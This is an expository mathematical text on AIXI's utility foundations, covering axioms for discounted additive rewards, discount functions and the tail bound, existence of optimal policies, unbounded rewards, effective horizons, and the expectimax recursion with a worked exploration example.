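τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M

In other words, the past must not change how the agent ranks possible futures. They show that preferences satisfy this and the four original axioms if and only if they have a utility of the form

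u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x) u(h), with m(x) > 0

Placing x in front of every lottery leaves the ranking unchanged, so the utilities with and without x can differ only by a positive affine transformation. Its constant r(x) is the reward for step x, and its factor m(x) multiplies the utility of everything that comes later. This factor may be greater than 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if γ(x) may also exceed 1. Shakerinava and colleagues show that without the continuity axiom, memoryless preferences lead to a list of rewards in strict order of priority.

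A stronger axiom, additivity, forces the multiplier to be 1, which makes the utility a plain sum of rewards. Memorylessness requires only that the order of two futures stay the same when the past changes. Additivity also fixes how much better one is than the other, because the ranking must still hold when the agent weighs that difference against other gambles. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh bring back a constant discount by giving the world a chance of 1 − γ of ending after every step.

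They also mention a simpler condition that can replace additivity if preferences are memoryless. Take two beginnings, τ_1 and τ_2, and two endings, τ_3 and τ_4. The agent must be indifferent when the endings trade places:

1/2 (τ_1·τ_3) + 1/2 (τ_2·τ_4) ~ 1/2 (τ_1·τ_4) + 1/2 (τ_2·τ_3)

Only the probability of each part matters, and it makes no difference which beginning goes with which ending.

For histories of a fixed length, this swap condition leads to AIXI's form, even with uneven weights, and it need only hold for beginnings of equal length. We choose one step as a baseline, such as standing idle, and set the utility of idling throughout to 0. By swapping one step at a time, we can then write the utility of any history as f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + …, where f_t(x_t) is the utility of doing x_t at time t and idling otherwise. If the owner also ranks gambles over a single step in the same way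 at every time, each f_t must be a multiple γ_t of a single function r, so the utility is Σ γ_t r(x_t). In an endless task, the weights γ_t must also have a finite sum.

Economists and decision theorists, including Gérard Debreu and Peter Fishburn, proved results of this kind decades ago for outcomes made of parts that can be combined freely. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh couldn't use them because each step in their model must start in the state where the last one ended, which rules out many combinations. In AIXI's histories any percept can follow any other, so this obstacle doesn't arise.

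### A discount that varies with state and action

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that even a constant discount rate is too restrictive. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff for ever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can never climb back up. The plans have these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
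| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, take one step along it, then jump down | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, take one step along it, then jump down twice | 60 |

These numbers don't look irrational, but no constant γ fits them if the reward depends only on the path and the action. A plan that takes one step along the middle path, followed by a future worth 80, is worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path would have to be better than staying on the high one, but in the table it is worse.

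A variable discount resolves the conflict. A step along the high path gets a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a step along the middle path gets a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875. Staying on the high path is then worth 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50.

Pitis derives this form from the four Von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and three more. The agent must be indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour. It must rank plans the same way before and after taking the action that comes first in all of them. And following a policy for more and more steps must bring the utility ever closer to that of following it for ever. Together they imply

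U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + D(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and follows policy Π from there. The discount D(s, a) can be greater than 1 at some steps, provided that the distant future fades in the long run. Pitis illustrates this with a slippery high path, on which the agent slides down to the middle half the time. With a factor of 1.2 on the high path, the utility of trying to stay there is still finite, at 182.5, because nobody stays up for ever.

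AIXI's discount weights γ_t depend only on time, so any other variation in the discount has to go into the rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe a designer who supplies rewards that are already discounted. AIXI's supervisor could do the same and then divide each reward by γ_t to cancel AIXI's own discounting, provided the results stay within the limits on reward size.

Pitis offers another way to keep a constant discount. For any γ below 1, the rewards R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility of acting optimally, make the same policy optimal as the original preferences do, but they may rank the other policies incorrectly. To compute these rewards, the designer must also know how the world behaves and what the best policy achieves there. AIXI is meant for cases where nobody knows this in advance.

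### Preferences that no additive sum captures

The swap condition makes it easy to test a preference. In the table, each of two steps is either good (level 1) or bad (level 0). An additive utility must give the same result in the last two columns.

| What the owner values | Good, good | Bad, bad | Good, bad | Bad, good | Even chance of the first two | Even chance of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
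| Sum of the levels | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with half weight on step 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Square root of the sum | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Worst moment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variety | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows fail, and changing the rewards or the weights can't fix them. All three owners can still satisfy the four Von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

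A preference for variety also violates the weaker axioms. An owner who wants two different rooms cleaned prefers the bedroom after the kitchen and the kitchen after the bedroom. Under temporal γ-indifference, a past step multiplies the gap between two futures by a factor that is never negative, so it can shrink the gap but can't reverse it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) recalls a related 2021 theorem that in every finite Markov world, one can divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones in a way that no Markov reward reproduces. In one of the standard examples, only the policies that act differently in two states are acceptable, which is again a demand for variety.

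An owner who judges a day by its worst moment violates both memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference. Suppose one future has a worst moment of 0.6 and another 0.4. The owner prefers the first, but after a past step at 0.2, both histories have a worst moment of 0.2 and the owner is indifferent, which memorylessness forbids. Temporal γ-indifference would allow this if γ(x) were 0. But the same step shrinks the gap between futures with worst moments of 0.6 and 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.1, which would require γ(x) to be 0.2.

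The square-root agent fails because its attitude to risk depends on what it has already earned. At the start it prefers a certain 0.4 to an even chance of 0 or 1. Once it has earned 1, without discounting, the certain option has utility √1.4 ≈ 1.18 and the gamble has expected utility (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21, so it gambles. But a risk-averse agent with utility 1 − e^{−G}, where G is the undiscounted total of the rewards, makes the same choice between gambles whatever it has earned. This utility satisfies memorylessness and also temporal γ-indifference, with a reward of 1 − e^{−r} and a factor of e^{−r} for each step. Only the requirement of fixed weights rules it out. AIXI's risk neutrality therefore comes from that requirement, and a general objection to memory would not be enough to justify it.

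People often have preferences like these. Economists call it complementarity when one experience changes the value of another, and Pitis notes that the older additive models excluded some forms of it. Pitis also cites a 2002 review that concluded that discounted additive utility "has little empirical support" as a description of human behaviour. This is weak evidence about what a rational agent should want, since people also break the other axioms, but it means a designer can't expect a person's goals to be additive.

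With AIXI, a supervisor who remembers the past can make up for some of this. To encourage variety, the supervisor gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot cleans a different room from last time. This works if the owner accepts that later variety counts for less. To score a history by its worst moment, the supervisor subtracts the size of the drop at each new low. After rescaling, this works for any fixed number of steps. It fails in an endless task, because a drop of a given size lowers the utility by the same amount however late it comes, and bounded rewards with shrinking weights can't express that.

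Memory doesn't help when the goal includes a limit on an average. Suppose the owner wants as many clean rooms as possible, with expected energy use of at most 1 unit. Plan A cleans two rooms using 1 unit and plan B cleans three using 2, so the owner prefers A. If each plan goes ahead with probability 1/2 and the robot otherwise stays off, B cleans 1.5 rooms on average using an expected 1 unit, while A cleans one on average, so the owner prefers B. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for such constrained goals. The limit applies to the whole lottery, so no way of scoring individual histories can express it.

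### Markov assumptions and AIXI's histories

Wyeth and Hutter remark that results deriving a sum of rewards from preferences typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't hold in AIXI's setting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorems, for example, concern Markov worlds. Pitis also relies on such assumptions, and further assumes that preferences over futures don't depend on the time or on earlier events.

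That is only partly true of Bowling and colleagues' work. Their environments and policies may depend on the whole history, as AIXI's do, and Abel and Ho name this as one of the two ways their work goes beyond the earlier analysis. Bowling and colleagues' theorem applies the Markov condition to the reward and the discount, and so to the goal. An owner's preference for variety violates this condition in any environment.

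The other theorems would apply to AIXI if we treated the complete history as the state. But each such state has only one possible past, so memorylessness would no longer rule anything out. A reward that depends on the state would then depend on the whole history, as in the telescoping construction.

Pitis suggests a middle option, merging histories that end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences over future plans. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest memory of this kind for tasks with a fixed end, which can be much smaller than the full history. The square-root agent only has to remember its total reward so far. The owner who wants variety only has to remember the last room, and the owner who cares about the worst moment only has to remember the lowest level so far.

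## The discount function and why its sum must converge

The axioms behind a weighted sum of rewards leave the weights themselves almost entirely open. AIXI needs weights with a finite sum. A discount function is a sequence of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, … with

Σ_{t=1}^{∞} γ_t < ∞

The weight that remains at step t is

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …

If γ_t = 2^{−t}, for example, then Γ_1 = 1, Γ_2 = 1/2 and Γ_11 is about 1/1000. The weights don't have to decrease at every step, and some may be zero. Leike uses this to cover agents with a fixed lifetime, by setting the weights to zero after the last step. Each weight depends on the time step at which the reward arrives, not on how far ahead that step is, so the reward at step 50 has weight γ_50 whether the agent is planning at step 1 or at step 49. This keeps the agent's plans from changing merely because time passes.

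With rewards between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and Γ_1. Late in the agent's life very little weight remains, so it is convenient to divide the expected remaining return by Γ_t:

V^π(h_{<t}) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_{<t}]

This value is a weighted average of expected future rewards and again lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by Γ_t doesn't change any decision, because Γ_t is the same for every policy.

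### Infinite returns and the agent that waits for ever

If every step had the same weight, a policy that earns 1 per step and one that earns 0.1 per step would both have an infinite return, so the agent could not rank them.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, compares two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent leads 90 to 36 in total reward. The second catches up at cycle 640 and leads 936 to 900 after 1,000 cycles. Which agent did better depends on how much early rewards count compared with late ones. If the reward in cycle t is weighted by γ^t, the second agent has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.9983.

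Even when every total is finite, there may be no best policy. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, and later Wyeth and Hutter, describe an agent that can collect a single reward at any step it chooses. The reward at step t is 1 − 1/t, so it is 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. If all steps count equally, waiting one more step is always better. An agent that follows this reasoning waits forever and gets nothing, although it could have had almost 1.

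If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, its best choice is to collect at step m. As m grows, the best time to collect gets later, and in the limit the agent never collects. The example also doesn't depend on infinitely many sizes of reward. The environment could instead give a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/t, and the expected rewards would be the same.

With weights γ^t, collecting at step t is worth γ^t (1 − 1/t). From step 2 onwards, waiting one more step multiplies this by γt²/(t² − 1), which is greater than 1 only while t² < 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95 the agent therefore collects 0.8 at step 5, and for γ = 0.999 it collects about 0.97 at step 32. The agent collects at some finite step for every γ below 1, but that step grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so in the limit the agent again never collects.

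### The tail bound

Suppose that at step t the agent ignores all rewards from step m on. Each ignored reward lies between 0 and 1, so in every possible future the ignored part of the return, γ_m r_m + γ_{m+1} r_{m+1} + …, lies between 0 and Γ_m. Its expectation must lie in the same range. Write V^{π,m} for the value that counts only the rewards before step m. Dividing by Γ_t gives

0 ≤ V^π(h_{<t}) − V^{π,m}(h_{<t}) ≤ Γ_m / Γ_t

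Because the weights have a finite sum, Γ_m shrinks to zero as m grows, so the agent can make the error arbitrarily small by looking far enough ahead. The same bound holds for every policy and environment.

Convergence also limits how much late decisions can matter. If two policies act alike from step t until step m, they have the same expected rewards up to then, so their values can differ by at most Γ_m/Γ_t.

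### Why a best policy exists

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a best policy exists if the weights have a finite sum, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many actions and observations. They treat two policies as close if they first differ at a late step. This makes the set of policies compact, so if value changes continuously from policy to policy, some policy attains the highest value.

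The same argument works without topology. Some sequence of deterministic policies has values that approach the supremum over all policies, including random ones, because a random policy's value is an average of the values of deterministic policies. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one. We keep those and discard the rest. Only finitely many histories are possible after step 1, so infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree on what to do at step 2. Repeating this for each later step builds a complete policy. For any m, this policy agrees until step m with policies arbitrarily far along the sequence. By the tail bound, its value differs from theirs by at most Γ_m/Γ_1, which goes to zero as m grows, so its value equals the supremum.

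This argument fails without a finite sum, as the waiting agent shows. The policies "collect at step 2", "collect at step 3" and so on have values that approach 1, but their limit is the policy "never collect", which has a value of 0. Without a tail bound, two policies can agree for a million steps and still differ in value by almost 1.

Finite action sets matter because an agent with infinitely many buttons, where button n gives reward 1 − 1/n, has no best button even in a single step. Finite percept sets keep the number of histories finite at each stage of the proof. Leike considers both restrictions natural, since they only mean that the agent receives and emits a finite amount of information per step.

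Lattimore and Hutter also state their theorem for some weights without a finite sum. They require that each policy's expected remaining value shrinks to zero over time, but this condition is too weak to guarantee a best policy. Every policy in the waiting example meets it, because nothing remains to be earned after the agent collects, and an agent that never collects earns nothing. Yet the example has no best policy. The remaining value would have to shrink at a common rate for all policies, which the tail bound guarantees when the weights have a finite sum.

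### Unbounded rewards

A finite sum of weights doesn't guarantee a finite return if the rewards can grow without limit. If rewards grow as fast as the weights shrink, the return is infinite.

AIXI's expected return can diverge even if the return is finite in each environment, because AIXI averages over infinitely many environments. For each positive integer k, there is an environment that gives a reward of 2^k at step 1 and nothing afterwards, whatever the agent does. A program for this environment needs to encode little more than the number k, which takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits. The environment's weight in the universal mixture is therefore at least some positive constant divided by k². Its contribution to the expected return is at least that constant times 2^k/k², and 2^k/k² is about 10 for k = 10 and over a million for k = 30. The contributions grow without limit, so their sum diverges.

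Other priors have the same problem. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that, for an agent learning about an unknown function, the expected values of a computable utility converge exactly when the utility is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this result to agents that interact with an environment. The extension assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability and that some computable function bounds these probabilities from below. The probabilities may still shrink far faster than AIXI's weights.

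The proof uses a function that grows faster still. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in a fixed list outputs before halting. No computable function stays above B from some point on. Each of these record-setting programs can be turned into an environment that works as follows:

1. It runs the program and obtains a number N.
2. It searches for a sequence of percepts with a utility of at least N. The search succeeds because the utility is computable and unbounded.
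3. It shows the agent this sequence, whatever the agent does.

Turning a program into an environment is a computable procedure, so a computable function of n also bounds the probabilities of these environments from below. Since B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, infinitely many of the environments have a utility larger than 1 divided by their probability. Each of them adds at least 1 to the expected utility, which therefore cannot converge. The expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and it is always undefined if the utility is also computably unbounded from below. The problem remains however much experience the agent has, because one can build such environments to match any history.

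de Blanc lists several ways out. One could shrink the class of environments, or choose an uncomputable utility. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence is unbounded but has a finite expectation. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility, and AIXI has one, since its return never exceeds Γ_1. The price is that some goals no longer fit. A designer who thinks every additional life saved is worth as much as the first, however many there are, does not have a bounded utility.

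### Effective horizons

The weights also determine how far ahead the agent has reason to look. Leike defines the ε-effective horizon at step t as the smallest number of steps k for which

Γ_{t+k} / Γ_t ≤ ε

The tail bound implies that an agent that plans only this far ahead loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value. Hutter uses ε = 1/2, as does the table, so the horizon contains at least half of the remaining weight.

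| Discounting | γ_t | Γ_t | Half-weight horizon | Example at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (m − t + 1)/2 | 4,501 steps if m = 10,000 |
| Geometric, 0 < γ < 1 | γ^t | γ^t/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 steps if γ = 0.95 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | t | 1,000 steps |
| Power, β > 1 | t^{−β} | about t^{1−β}/(β − 1) | about (2^{1/(β−1)} − 1)t | about 3,000 steps if β = 1.5 |

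A finite horizon weights all rewards within the agent's lifetime equally, but the designer has to know that lifetime in advance. Hutter objects that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it performs.

Geometric discounting gives the agent the same horizon at every age. With γ = 0.95, half of the remaining weight always lies in the next 14 steps and 99% in the next 90. According to *Universal Intelligence*, a reward of 0.7 at this rate counts as about 0.42 if it is 10 steps away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 steps away. For every fixed horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Hutter also cites results showing that, when an agent chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates, even a policy that is optimal given the agent's beliefs can settle permanently on an inferior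 machine for any γ below 1.

With quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from step t on sum to 1/t, and half of that sum remains at step 2t. An agent at step 100 therefore has a half-weight horizon of 100 steps, and an agent at step 10,000 has a horizon of 10,000 steps. Hutter recommends this kind of discounting because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale, and compares it to people, who at age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

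Suppose each of the two agents from the earlier example earns 0.9 per step and can switch to a method that earns 0.2 per step for 80 steps and 1 per step after that. Switching is better only if more than 7/8 of the remaining discount weight lies beyond those 80 steps. The agent with γ = 0.95 never switches, because that share is always about 1.7%. For the agent with quadratic weights, the share at step t is t/(t + 80), so switching is better after step 560.

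A young agent, however, is very short-sighted, because quadratic weights put half of the total on the first step and 99% on the first 99. Any discounting that favours early steps also gives the least weight to the period when the agent has learnt the most. For this reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tests agents on trials of fixed length without discounting.

### Long-run averages and discounted values

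An agent could avoid discounting by maximising its average reward over an infinite lifetime. But no finite part of its life affects that average, so it could waste the first million steps without lowering it. The average may also not converge.

Still, Hutter proves that if the average U_m of the first m rewards has a limit as m grows, and the discounted value V_k of the rewards from step k on has a limit as k grows, the two limits are equal. This holds for every sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 and for all weights that have a finite sum and never increase from one step to the next. If the weights can increase, the limits can differ. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the weights are zero whenever the reward is 1, the discounted value is always 0 while the average tends to 1/2.

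One half of the proof rewrites the discounted value in terms of averages:

V_k = (1/Γ_k) Σ_{j≥k} (γ_j − γ_{j+1}) · [j U_j − (k − 1) U_{k−1}]

If all averages from some point on lie within ε of a limit α, then the discounted value V_k eventually lies within (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k)ε of α. For quadratic weights, kγ_k/Γ_k is k/(k + 1), so the error stays below 3ε and V_k converges whenever the average does. For geometric weights, kγ_k/Γ_k is (1 − γ)k, which grows without limit, so the bound does not establish convergence.

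With geometric discounting, the discounted value can fail to converge over time even when the average reward converges. The average of the alternating rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … tends to 1/2, but their normalized discounted value is 1/(1 + γ) when the next reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) when it is 0. For γ = 0.95, the value alternates forever between about 0.513 and 0.487 because the horizon is too short to smooth out the changes in reward.

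If the horizon grows faster than the agent's age, the discounted value can converge even when the average reward does not. For example, when rewards come in alternating runs of ones and zeros that double in length, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Weights of 1/(k ln² k) spread over more and more of these runs as the agent ages, so the discounted value tends to 1/2. Under quadratic and other power weights, the horizon grows in proportion to age, and the average reward has a limit exactly when the discounted value does.

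The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same rewards, so the choice of discount function can still leave an agent permanently worse off. In the switching example, the average and the discounted value agree in the long run for each agent, but the agent with γ = 0.95 keeps earning 0.9 while the agent with quadratic weights ends up earning 1.

### Limiting the environment's total reward instead

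For a measure of intelligence, a discount rate is an unwelcome free parameter, since each rate gives a different measure. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, therefore remove it. They observe that discounting does two jobs. It makes the sum of rewards finite, and it expresses a preference about when rewards arrive. Both jobs can be left to the environment by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The value of a policy is then simply the expected sum of its rewards:

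V^π = E[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …] ≤ 1

An environment can favour early success by giving smaller rewards for late success. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that this allows more complicated preferences about timing than a fixed list of weights does. However, it takes away the designer's direct control over how short-sighted the agent is.

Legg and Hutter apply the limit on rewards to a separate goal system, which interprets what happens in the universe and assigns the rewards. This is their reply to the objection that nothing requires the universe itself to limit rewards. The reply works when a designer builds the goal system, but it is less useful for testing agents on arbitrary programs because, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* points out, there is in practice no way to know whether a program will stay within the limit. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of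 Intelligence* (2023) also makes discounting part of the environments, and considers only those in which every policy has a well-defined value.

The limit also restricts how often an environment can give rewards. If there are finitely many possible rewards, as Legg and Hutter assume, one of them is the smallest positive reward. If it is 0.01, an environment can give at most 100 positive rewards in total. A discount function allows a reward of 1 at every step, because the shrinking weights keep the discounted sum finite.

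The limit also doesn't rule out the waiting problem, since an agent that collects a single reward of 1 − 1/t at time t never receives more than 1 in total. An intelligence measure still works in this case because it only requires the value of each given policy. But AIXI is defined as a policy with the highest value, so it doesn't exist if every policy can be improved on.

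## The recursive value function and how AIXI picks an action

The value function gives the expected remaining return of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h_{<t}, divided by the remaining discount weight:

V_ν^π(h_{<t}) = (1/Γ_t) · E_ν^π[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_{<t}]

The expectation is over all the futures that π and ν can produce together after h_{<t}. If no discount weight remains (Γ_t = 0), Leike sets the value to 0.

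Computing this directly would mean averaging over infinitely long futures. A recursion breaks the calculation into single steps.

### From expected return to a recursion

Write h for the history before step t, and V(ha) for the value when the agent takes action a at step t and follows π afterwards. The policy picks a with probability π(a | h), so

V(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) V(ha)

The formula for V(ha) takes four steps:

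1. Multiply by Γ_t and separate the next reward from the later ones: Γ_t V(ha) = E[γ_t r_t + (γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …) | ha].
2. Split the expectation according to the next percept e, which has probability ν(e | ha) and contains the reward r_t: Γ_t V(ha) = Σ_e ν(e | ha) (γ_t r_t + E[γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | hae]).
3. The expectation that remains is the expected return from step t+1 onwards, after the history hae. By definition this is Γ_{t+1} V(hae).
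4. Divide by Γ_t.

The result is

V(ha) = (1/Γ_t) Σ_e ν(e | ha) (γ_t r_t + Γ_{t+1} V(hae))

Step 2 assumes that the probabilities of the next percepts add up to 1. If they add up to less, this recursion gives a different value from an older "iterative" formula, which a later section covers.

Since Γ_t = γ_t + Γ_{t+1}, the coefficients γ_t/Γ_t and Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t add up to 1. The value is therefore a weighted average of the next reward and the next value, and the discount function determines the weights. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.95, the next reward always has a weight of 5%. With the quadratic discount function γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), its weight is 1/(t+1), which is 50% at step 1 and 1% at step 99.

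The lamp machine shows the recursion at work. It lights up green or red at step 1, is dark at step 2, and at step 3 pays 1 for "left" after green or "right" after red. Suppose the agent lives for these three steps and weights them equally, so Γ_1 = 3, Γ_2 = 2 and Γ_3 = 1. It presses left with probability 0.8 after green and always presses right after red. The calculation runs backwards:

- At step 3, the value is 0.8 after green and 1 after red.
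- At step 2, there is no reward, so the value is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 after green and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 after red.
- At step 1, the value is (0 + 2 × 0.45)/3 = 0.3, where 0.45 is the average of 0.4 and 0.5.

This agrees with the direct calculation, in which the agent expects a total reward of 0.9 over three steps.

An endless task has no last step, so we pick a distant step m, set all values there to 0 and work backwards from it. By the tail bound, the error at step t is at most Γ_m/Γ_t. The same bound shows that the recursion has only one solution with values between 0 and 1. Two such solutions can differ by at most Γ_m/Γ_t at step t for every m, and this ratio goes to 0 as m grows, so they must be equal.

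### From a given policy to the best one

The optimal value V* is the highest value that any policy achieves. Its recursion has a maximum where the policy's probabilities stood:

V*(h) = max_a V*(ha)

V*(ha) = (1/Γ_t) Σ_e ν(e | ha) (γ_t r_t + Γ_{t+1} V*(hae))

The maximum is correct for two reasons. The value of a policy that randomises is an average of its actions' values, so it can't exceed the value of the best action. A policy also specifies what to do after each history separately, so the best continuation after one percept never conflicts with the best one after another. In the lamp machine, taking the maximum replaces the 0.8 after green with 1, which raises the value at the start from 0.3 to 1/3.

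The recursion also counts later rewards towards the value of the early actions that made them possible. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of a series of chess games in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each win and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly, because all legal moves before the final one earn the same reward. Under the recursion, a position one move from victory has a high value, which raises the value of the position before it, and so on back to the opening.

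Substituting the recursion into itself again and again gives an explicit formula:

V*(h_{<t}) = lim_{m→∞} (1/Γ_t) max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · Π_{k=t}^{m} ν(e_k | h_{<k} a_k)

Computer scientists call this calculation expectimax because it alternates between expectations and maxima. Hutter points out in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the order has to be chronological. The maximum over a_{t+1} comes after the sum over e_t and before the sum over e_{t+1}, so the agent can adapt that action to the percept it has just seen but not to one that hasn't arrived.

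Moving all the maxima to the front would fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. In the lamp machine, an agent following such a plan gets 1/2 on average, while the correct order gives 1. Moving all the maxima to the back would give the value for an agent that knows every future percept and could therefore win every bet on future coin tosses.

### The formal definition of AIXI

The universal mixture ξ gives a probability for the next percept after every history and action, so it has the form of an environment, and all the formulas above apply to it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define AIXI as an optimal policy for ξ:

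π*(h) ∈ argmax_a V_ξ*(ha)

Here argmax_a is the set of actions with the highest value. Replacing ξ with the true environment μ in this rule gives AIMU, an agent that already knows its environment and only has to plan.

For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, the rule written out in full is

a_t ∈ argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) Σ_ν 2^{−K(ν)} ν(e_{1:m} || a_{1:m})

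The formula omits the factor 1/Γ_t and the probability of the past percepts because they are the same for every action. For an endless life, AIXI compares the limits of the actions' values as m grows. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives an undiscounted version whose last sum is over programs instead of environments. Each program that reproduces the percepts has weight 2^{−length}.

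When several actions share the highest value, AIXI may take any of them or choose among them at random. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests using the alphabetically first policy to make the choice unique. "AIXI" can therefore refer to many policies, even for a fixed universal machine and discount function. These policies all have the same expected return under ξ, but their returns in the actual environment can be very different. Leike and Hutter show that it is hard to determine whether actions are tied, which is part of the reason AIXI is so far from computable.

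The definition requires the best action after every history, including histories that the agent will never see. Leike notes that a policy with the optimal value at the start also acts optimally after every history that it can reach. A policy that is only nearly optimal at the start can do badly later. With weights γ_t = 2^{−t}, an agent can act optimally for ten steps and then earn nothing, and its value at the start is at most about 0.001 below the optimum. Its value at step 11 is 0, though the optimum there could be 1.

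### A two-step example of exploration

An agent presses one of two buttons at each of two steps. Button A gives a reward of 0.4 in every environment. Button B always gives 1 under the first hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.3, and always gives 0 under the second, which has a weight of 0.7. The reward at step 1 has a discount weight of 1, and the reward at step 2 has a discount weight of g.

The recursion starts with step 2, where the agent's beliefs depend on what happened at step 1.

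| Step 1 | Weight of "B pays" afterwards | Expected reward from A | Expected reward from B | Best choice at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | A, worth 0.4 |
| B, reward 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | B, worth 1 |
| B, reward 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | A, worth 0.4 |

Both hypotheses predict the same reward from A, so pressing A leaves the weights unchanged. The expected returns at step 1 are

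A first: 0.4 + 0.4g

B first: 0.3 × (1 + g) + 0.7 × (0 + 0.4g) = 0.3 + 0.58g

Dividing both values by Γ_1 = 1 + g would normalise them without changing which is larger. The agent tries B exactly when 0.18g > 0.1, or when g is above 5/9 (about 0.56). At g = 1, trying B is worth 0.88 and A is worth 0.8. At g = 0.5, trying B is worth 0.59 and A is worth 0.6.

Trying B lowers the expected reward at step 1 by 0.1. But the agent has a 30% chance of discovering that B gives 0.6 more reward than A, which adds 0.18 to the expected reward at step 2. If B turns out to be worthless, the agent goes back to A and loses nothing further.

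The calculation contains only rewards and probabilities, with no bonus for exploring. The agent explores because the mixture's predictions for step 2 depend on the percept at step 1. The probability that B gives a reward at step 2 is 0.3 if the agent hasn't tried it, but 1 if it gave one at step 1. An agent that planned with its weights frozen at 0.3 and 0.7 would always choose A at step 2, so it would value "B first" at 0.3 + 0.4g and never try B, whatever the value of g. An agent that planned with only the more probable hypothesis wouldn't try B either.

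If the agent knew which hypothesis was true, the two steps would be independent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* generalizes this to any known environment made up of independent episodes, such as separate games, where the best action depends only on the current episode. This fails for a mixture of such environments, because the same unknown hypothesis governs every episode, and what the agent learns in one is useful in the next.

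Leike warns against the common simplification of treating the Bayes-optimal policy as pure exploitation. Genewein and colleagues contrast AIXI's exploration with that of agents that receive a bonus for novelty. Suppose a third button gives a reward of 0.39 and displays a random pattern. A large enough novelty bonus would keep an agent pressing it forever. AIXI would never press it in this example, because the pattern doesn't help with any later choice.

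### How the discount and the beliefs limit exploration

The same comparison works for longer lives. Trying B at step t lowers the expected return from that step by 0.1γ_t and raises the expected return from later steps by 0.18Γ_{t+1}. Trying it now is better than never trying it if Γ_{t+1}/γ_t, the later discount weight relative to the current one, is above 5/9. With geometric discounting over an endless life, this holds for γ above about 0.36. The agent needs less patience than in the two-step example because it can use the discovery for the rest of its life.

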